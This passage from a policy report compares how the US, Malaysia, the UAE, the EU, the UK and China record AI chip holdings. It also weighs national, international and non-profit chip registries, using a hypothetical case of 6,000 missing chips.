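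The holder could also collect less data. Brightwater could keep its list of serial numbers at the site and give the government only a digital fingerprint of the list, which would expose any later change. But the holder couldn't compare the serial numbers with the manufacturer's, so it wouldn't learn which 6,000 chips were missing until the inspector arrived. Coded serial numbers are a compromise, since they allow matching as long as the key stays secret.

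Publishing only totals protects individual companies if the totals are chosen carefully. If only two companies operated in Ohio and the register showed 90,000 chips there, a company with 30,000 could work out that its competitor had 60,000. Statistical agencies therefore withhold totals that rest on too few companies or that one company dominates. They often have to withhold a second figure, because anyone with the national total and the totals for the other 49 states could calculate Ohio's.

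Keeping the records apart carries its own security risk because it gives a spy three systems to try, although each would yield less. Manufacturers, utilities and data center operators also already have much of this information, and a smaller company may guard it less well than a government agency would. The case for separation is strongest for addresses, serial numbers and power connections. Agencies could share site codes and quantities at much lower risk, and those are enough to reveal the Ohio gap.

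### International and non-profit registers

Several proposals would add an international register above the national one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a global registry of computing hardware, a documented chain of custody for chips, and identity checks on people who buy or use computing power. The body holding the national register could supply data for the first two from sales and transfer reports. The identity checks would require information about cloud customers, which the specimen entry leaves out.

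Scher and Thiergart would start with declarations and physical inspections, or with monitoring at chip factories. Inspectors could count the chips at each data center and install cameras to make sure none were removed unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart consider tracking chips through the supply chain more reliable than searching for secret data centers.

Any of these plans would require a national holder to provide an opening inventory with a fixed date, chip identifiers that other countries also use, prompt notice of exports, and access for inspectors. If Brightwater had sold its 6,000 chips to a company in Singapore, the American holder would report that the chips had left, and its Singaporean counterpart would report that they had arrived. An international body could match the two reports, as the IAEA does with nuclear material that crosses borders.

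American law does not clearly allow the holder to send that report. The confidentiality clause in the Export Control Reform Act protects information from public release when the government furnishes it under an international agreement. But the clause's rules on sharing mention only federal agencies, Congress and the GAO, so Congress would probably have to authorize regular transfers to an international registry. If the data came from a statistical survey, the holder would also need the companies' consent or a change in the law.

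AI safety researchers have discussed having an international non-profit keep the register instead. Buyers and sellers would both confirm each transfer, perhaps within a week. Some supporters want the entries to be public by default, so that outsiders could find errors and the non-profit would have no secrets to guard. Journalists might then notice the Ohio gap before any regulator did, but thieves could also read the entries.

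A non-profit would have no power to subpoena Brightwater or enter its building, and BIS could not normally give it licensing records to publish. The non-profit would depend on national authorities to verify companies' identities, inspect sites and punish false reports. It might also encourage reporting with a refundable deposit. If the manufacturer paid 5 percent of each chip's price and the registered owner could reclaim it over several years, the deposits on the missing 6,000 chips would total $7.5 million. Smugglers would give that up for $150 million worth of chips, but the registrar could at least use the unclaimed deposits to identify which chips to look for.

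## How the choice differs between countries

An international registry would depend on national records, and few governments have an agency like BIS, whose rules reach most of the advanced AI chips sold anywhere. An agency that licenses exports should know a lot in a country that designs or makes chips, and very little in one that only buys them. The number of AI chips in a country at the end of a year is:

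S = S₀ + M + I − X − L

*S₀* is the number of chips at the start of the year, *M* the number made in the country, *I* the number imported, *X* the number exported, and *L* the number that owners scrapped or lost. An export-control agency routinely records only *X*.

### Countries that export chips

Taiwan is the clearest example of an exporting country, since its factories send abroad nearly all the AI chips they make. If such a country made 1 million chips in a year and exported 980,000, its export office could track 98 percent of the output but couldn't reliably work out how many chips had stayed. A 1 percent error in the export figure would be 9,800 chips, almost half of the 20,000 left in the country. Even a country that exports nearly all its chips would therefore need its data centers to declare the chips they hold.

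The United States regulates chips as an exporter, but most of the chips in its data centers arrive from abroad, often inside servers assembled in Taiwan or Mexico. BIS therefore has much the same gap in domestic coverage as an importing country's agency, though unlike that agency, it deals regularly with Nvidia and AMD.

### Malaysia's missing list of importers

Malaysia hosts many foreign-owned data centers and has so far tried to control their chips only through an export office. On July 14, 2025, its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) began requiring a permit to send American AI chips out of or through the country. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) based the rule on a catch-all provision of the Strategic Trade Act 2010.

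Under MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, the exporter emails a form to the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before a shipment, and the Secretariat decides whether the shipment needs a permit. The exporter must give the chip model and quantity, the end user's name and address, the route and the final destination, and state whether the country of origin has authorized the re-export. The form has no field for serial numbers. The main threshold is a total processing performance of 4,800, calculated with the same formula that BIS uses, so officials in the two countries could compare their records without converting units.

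A company that knowingly breaks the rule faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit (roughly $5 million), the price of 200 chips at $25,000 each. An individual can also go to prison for up to ten years.

None of this applies to a company that imports chips and keeps them. If Malaysian data centers imported 100,000 chips in a year and re-exported 5,000, the secretariat would have forms for only the 5,000. Customs officers record imports, but under tariff codes that group AI servers with many other computers. On December 1, 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026). Johari had asked the United States to name the companies and data center operators buying the chips, so that Malaysia could list them in its own registry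 and check whether the chips later left the country.

This is good evidence for the argument based on a country's place in the chip trade, since the minister in charge of the export office was describing the gap that the formula predicts. It also shows how much an importing country can depend on an exporting country's records. BIS now requires licenses for many chip sales to Malaysia and requires reports on others, so it may soon have a better list of Malaysia's new importers than Malaysia does. Its list of earlier sales is probably incomplete, so Nvidia's customer records might be more useful for those.

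American law may also delay the answer to a foreign government's request for information. The Secretary of Commerce could probably release a single list in the national interest, but the confidentiality clause in export law does not clearly allow regular updates.

Malaysia could collect the information for a register itself. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), a Reuters story from November 12, reports that the government was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips. The government wants companies that plan to build data centers to disclose the operator, the location and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells). Because these disclosures would describe plans, someone would have to check them after the chips arrived, and existing sites would need a separate declaration.

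The same story shows how a missing legal power can limit a government's response. Reporters asked Johari about Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose imports exceeded Nvidia's count of its chips. Johari had no plans to investigate, and saw no law he could use if the company had bought the chips for its own data centers. A week later, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reported that customs and enforcement agencies would help with a review.

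By then Washington had announced its new chip rule, and in November it also blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliates. Malaysia has ordered the operators of its 117 approved data center projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with the seven companies, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). MITI can therefore give the operators orders even though it doesn't know what chips they have.

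Malaysia's promises to the United States have limits. Johari said operators should comply with the American restrictions, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim promised to enforce export laws. But Anwar refused to accept conditions that would keep Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia.

MITI would have a conflict of interest as registry holder, because it also promotes investment. Data center investment in Malaysia has totaled nearly $100 billion since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). An official who found 5,000 chips missing might hesitate to report it and embarrass a large investor. But concealing the gap could also be expensive. Banking executives cited in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) said about half of the financing deals for upcoming data centers had stalled. If poor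 records put Malaysia's chip supply at risk, the ministry has a commercial reason to keep good ones.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) imports its AI chips too, but a few large, state-linked companies buy most of them, so the government should find it much easier to learn who has them. In May 2025 the UAE promised the United States to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. That November the US Commerce Department allowed G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

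Those conditions give BIS information about chips inside the UAE, and they have mattered more since July 2026, when BIS stopped requiring individual licenses for some buyers there.

In the UAE, the Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation issues permits for trade in sensitive goods. No public document appears to show whether that office counts AI chips or the government relies on the companies' own inventories. An exporting country can thus end up with the most detailed official record of an importing country's chips. That may suit the US government, but the UAE would need its own copy to find errors or to take part in an international registry as an equal.

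### The European Union

The European Union exports the machines that make chips but imports nearly all of its AI chips. Its export officials are in an even weaker position than Malaysia's, because no EU-wide office issues licenses. Each member state licenses exports from its own territory, using the common list of controlled goods in the Dual-Use Regulation. The Dutch government can therefore see which foreign factories receive chip-making machines from ASML, which dominates the market for the most advanced ones. But a server sent from a warehouse in Rotterdam to a data center in Finland generally needs no license, because it stays within the single market.

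The EU has more information about the buildings. According to the European Commission, the revised Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 made reporting compulsory for data centers with a power demand above 500 kilowatts, and a 2024 regulation set out what they must report. The threshold applies to the power demand of the computing equipment, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a summary by the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA). At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, a site with about 360 of them would have to report. The threshold is half that of the survey EIA is planning, and the first reporting deadline was in September 2024.

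Operators report each May on the previous year, either to the European database or to a national platform. The information falls into three groups:

- Energy and sustainability: installed power, electricity and water use, and reused heat, for example.
- Computing equipment: the capacity of servers and storage.
- Data traffic: the amount of data entering and leaving the site.

Each report also gives the data center's owner, operator and location. A chip registry would need all three, although the owner listed here is the owner of the building, not necessarily of the chips. Server capacity is reported as a performance score rather than a count of AI chips, so officials could not tell from it that a data center held, say, 4,096 H100s. A cluster that started up in January 2026 might not appear in a report until May 2027, 16 months later.

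Many operators have not reported. *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*, from the International Institute of Refrigeration, gives about 770 reporting sites in the first round, some 36 percent of those eligible, which leaves nearly 1,400 missing. Governments were partly to blame. Dietrich (2025), in *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention*, found that at the end of January 2025, 21 countries had not passed the national rules that reporting required. Three had not named a representative to start the process, so operators in those three could not use the EU database. The low response therefore reflects how 27 governments put the law into effect as much as companies' willingness to disclose.

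The EU's third candidate is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A developer must notify the Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, and must document how much computing power and time the training took. The AI Office can demand information and evaluate models, and since August 2026 it can also seek fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

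These powers cover models, not chip holdings. If a developer reported using 5 × 10²⁵ operations over 90 days, the AI Office could estimate that the developer used about 16,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed. Those chips might well be in Texas, because the AI Act covers models sold in Europe wherever they were trained. But if a Frankfurt data center rented out 16,000 H100s to hundreds of customers, the AI Office might have no reason to count them.

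The energy database is the closest of the three to a registry. It already lists the owner, operator and site, and its reporting threshold is low enough to support the AI Act. About 3,200 H100s could pass the act's compute threshold in 90 days, and they would need 4.5 megawatts, nine times the reporting minimum. The Commission could add the number and type of AI chips to the questions about computing equipment.

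The first step would be to show that a chip count serves the directive's purpose, which is to save energy. That seems defensible, since AI chips now account for much of the growth in data center power use, but serial numbers and resale notices would be harder to justify. The Commission has recently worked on rating data centers instead. It consulted on a draft rating scheme in April 2026, and Jones Day's *Green Data Centers Pioneering Energy Efficiency and Sustainability in the EU* (2026) describes a plan for the database to generate electronic labels from operators' reports. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticizes the draft for not addressing the efficiency of the computing equipment, which includes the chips.

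The database publishes totals for countries and the whole EU, but the 2024 regulation keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. An EU registry would therefore need a separate rule to let export officials see entries.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom designs some chips but, like the EU, imports most of the chips it uses to train AI models. The Export Control Joint Unit, part of the Department for Business and Trade, licenses exports of controlled goods. A British cloud company that buys 4,000 chips for a data hall in Wales does not need a licence from the unit.

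The UK's AI Security Institute has the technical staff described earlier, but it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own, so ministers can change its work. In 2024 the government promised a law on the most powerful AI models but has not introduced it. That law could have let the institute demand chip declarations.

Ofgem, which regulates electricity and gas in Great Britain, is more independent of ministers. It licenses the companies that run the networks, but a data center is normally a customer of those companies and needs no license. The network companies therefore have data centers' addresses and requested capacities. Ofgem could require them, through their license conditions, to report large data centers, much as PJM's utilities must, but it would still have to get information about the chips from someone else.

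A fourth route may be more promising. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, covers data centers with at least 1 megawatt of computing capacity, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. The science department and Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise their security, so they would need to know who operates each site and where it is. One megawatt corresponds to about 700 H100s. The specimen cluster, with nearly 6 megawatts of computing equipment in a British hall, would be covered if Brightwater rented it out but not if Brightwater kept the chips for its own use. Because the bill's purpose is to keep services running and secure, the regulators might accept a network diagram without requiring a chip count.

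### China

China is building its own chip supply, and its government has gone further than the others in trying to count computing capacity. The main body involved in the count is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees both chip makers and telecommunications companies. The Ministry of Commerce, which is the export authority, has no visible part in it.

Shanghai's industry commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会) carried out the local count under an order from MIIT. Its notice, *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025), required companies to register every computing center with more than 100 standard racks. A standard rack draws 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts, which is half the EU's threshold and enough to power about 180 H100s. Companies had to enter each center separately in the China Computing Power Platform, an online system for monitoring and renting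 out computing capacity.

Three months later, MIIT, the National Development and Reform Commission and the National Data Administration ordered a broader census. The Shanghai commission's notice for it, 上海市经济和信息化委员会 (2025), covers sites that companies had built, were building or planned to build. Companies had to report how many chips they had and what share were Chinese, along with investment, computing capacity and the share of rack space in use. If a company reported 10,000 chips at a site and 40 percent were Chinese, officials would know that the other 6,000 were foreign. BIS would want that figure, which may be one reason the notice forbade companies to leak or sell the data.

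The census had weaknesses as a register. Companies had five days to respond, and in principle could not change their answers after submitting them. Under the notice, they could also be held accountable for poor data, so a company that found a mistake a week later would have had good reason not to report it.

MIIT has since tried to replace occasional questionnaires with automatic reporting. 王 and 孙 (2026) report in *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作* that in January 2026 it ordered automated monitoring of all 31 mainland provinces and the most important computing companies by the end of the year, with checks on data quality. In September, 周 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua, in *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测*, that all 31 provincial platforms had joined the national system, and acknowledged that China had previously lacked a clear count of its computing resources.

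A second system, at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, monitored 1.37 million petaFLOPS, about 72 percent of China's AI computing capacity, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). (One petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly one H100 at 16-bit precision.) The remaining 28 percent would equal more than 500,000 H100s if the Chinese figures use that precision, which the article does not specify. The National Data Administration is developing a national platform of this kind. According to its annual report, summarized in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), 1,129 facilities are under monitoring.

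Official totals have risen quickly:

| Date | AI computing capacity (million petaFLOPS) | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1.59 | National Data Administration |
| End of June 2026 | 2.19 | MIIT |
| End of September 2026 | 2.59 | MIIT |

The June figure comes from 每经网's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026) and the September figure from 第一财经's *工信部：截至9月底，我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS，同比增长146%* (2026). If the totals are comparable, capacity grew by 63 percent in nine months, and an annual survey like the EU's would have been badly out of date by the autumn. But the two agencies may count differently, and some of the increase may be existing chips that MIIT found as its monitoring expanded.

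China collects this information to plan construction and match customers with spare capacity, not to catch smugglers, so the likely errors are different. Smugglers want to declare too few chips, but local officials hoping for credit or funding may want to declare too many. A company with restricted American chips might report them honestly to Beijing and deny having them to everyone else.

The Chinese government does not appear to have published the results of the 2025 census. Official sources do not show how the MIIT and Pengcheng systems fit together, whether either one records serial numbers and resales, whether military sites are included, or whether inspectors ever count the chips. China has an extensive system for measuring capacity, but without these details nobody abroad can tell whether it amounts to a registry.

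### What each body already records

In several countries, a body other than the three candidates holds the most useful records, usually one that approves or supervises data centers. The last column lists these bodies.

| Country | Export-control body | AI body | Energy body | Other body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | BIS: licensed exports, but little on domestic chips | CAISSI: model tests | NERC and EIA: larger sites, once their plans take effect | None |
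| European Union | National authorities: licensed exports to countries outside the EU | AI Office: computing power used to train large models | European Commission: owner, operator, location and power of sites above 500 kW, with many missing | None |
| United Kingdom | Export Control Joint Unit: licensed exports | AI Security Institute: model tests | Network companies regulated by Ofgem: addresses and capacity | Science department and Ofcom: operators and sites, under the cybersecurity bill |
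| Malaysia | MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat: AI chips leaving or passing through | National AI Office: no known chip records | Tenaga Nasional, the main utility: customers and power use | MITI: approved data center projects, with chip numbers if the proposed law passes |
| United Arab Emirates | Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation: permits, with no public information on AI chips | No known chip records | No public information on AI sites | BIS, in the United States: reports from approved buyers |
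| China | Ministry of Commerce: licensed exports | Cyberspace Administration: public AI services | Local inspectors: energy use of large computing sites | MIIT and National Data Administration: computing capacity, and chip numbers in the 2025 census |
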